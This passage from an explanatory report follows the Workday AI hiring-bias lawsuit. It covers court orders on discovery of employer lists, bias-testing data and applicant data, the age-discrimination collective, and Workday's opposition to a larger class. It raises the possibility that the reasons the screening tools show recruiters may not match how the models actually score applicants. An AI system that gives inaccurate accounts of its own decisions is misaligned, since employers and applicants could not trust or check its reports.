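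Workday's reply is a claim about the decision basis, and a requirement table full of legitimate qualifications can't prove it, since one of them could be a proxy for race or age. Testing the claim would require access to the tools or data on their results, and the plaintiffs have had mixed success in getting this:

- **Employers that used the tools:** In July 2025, Judge Rita Lin ordered Workday to list the employers that had used its AI screening, and included HiredScore, as The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case* reported. HR Dive reported that the list would go to a third-party administrator and cover all three tools.
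- **Bias tests and applicant data:** The plaintiffs asked for both. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* notes a dispute over whether attorney-client privilege protected the bias-testing data. On May 29, 2026, the court denied their motion for two key categories of evidence, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). It held that Workday can't be forced to produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday doesn't control that data in the legal sense.
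- **Other documents:** Workday has produced volumes of documents. In an order available from Justia, the court remarked that the plaintiffs' lawyers seemed not to have reviewed whole volumes for several months.

None of these reported orders requires Workday to show that the reasons recruiters see match how its models score applicants. The plaintiffs don't need that evidence for a disparate impact claim, which depends more on outcomes than on explanations.

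The case has continued despite several attempts to end it. In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claims as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that on June 22, 2026, Judge Lin let claims under California's employment discrimination law continue but granted other parts of Workday's motion to dismiss. These rulings don't establish that the tools discriminate.

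In September, the plaintiffs asked to represent a larger class, which could include millions of people. On November 10, Workday opposed this and asked the judge to dissolve the existing age-discrimination group. It argues that the plaintiffs can't show that the tools were used against them in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). If Workday is right, its explanations, like Dayforce's, might be faithful for one employer and not for another. Judge Lin plans to hear arguments on the larger class in March 2027.
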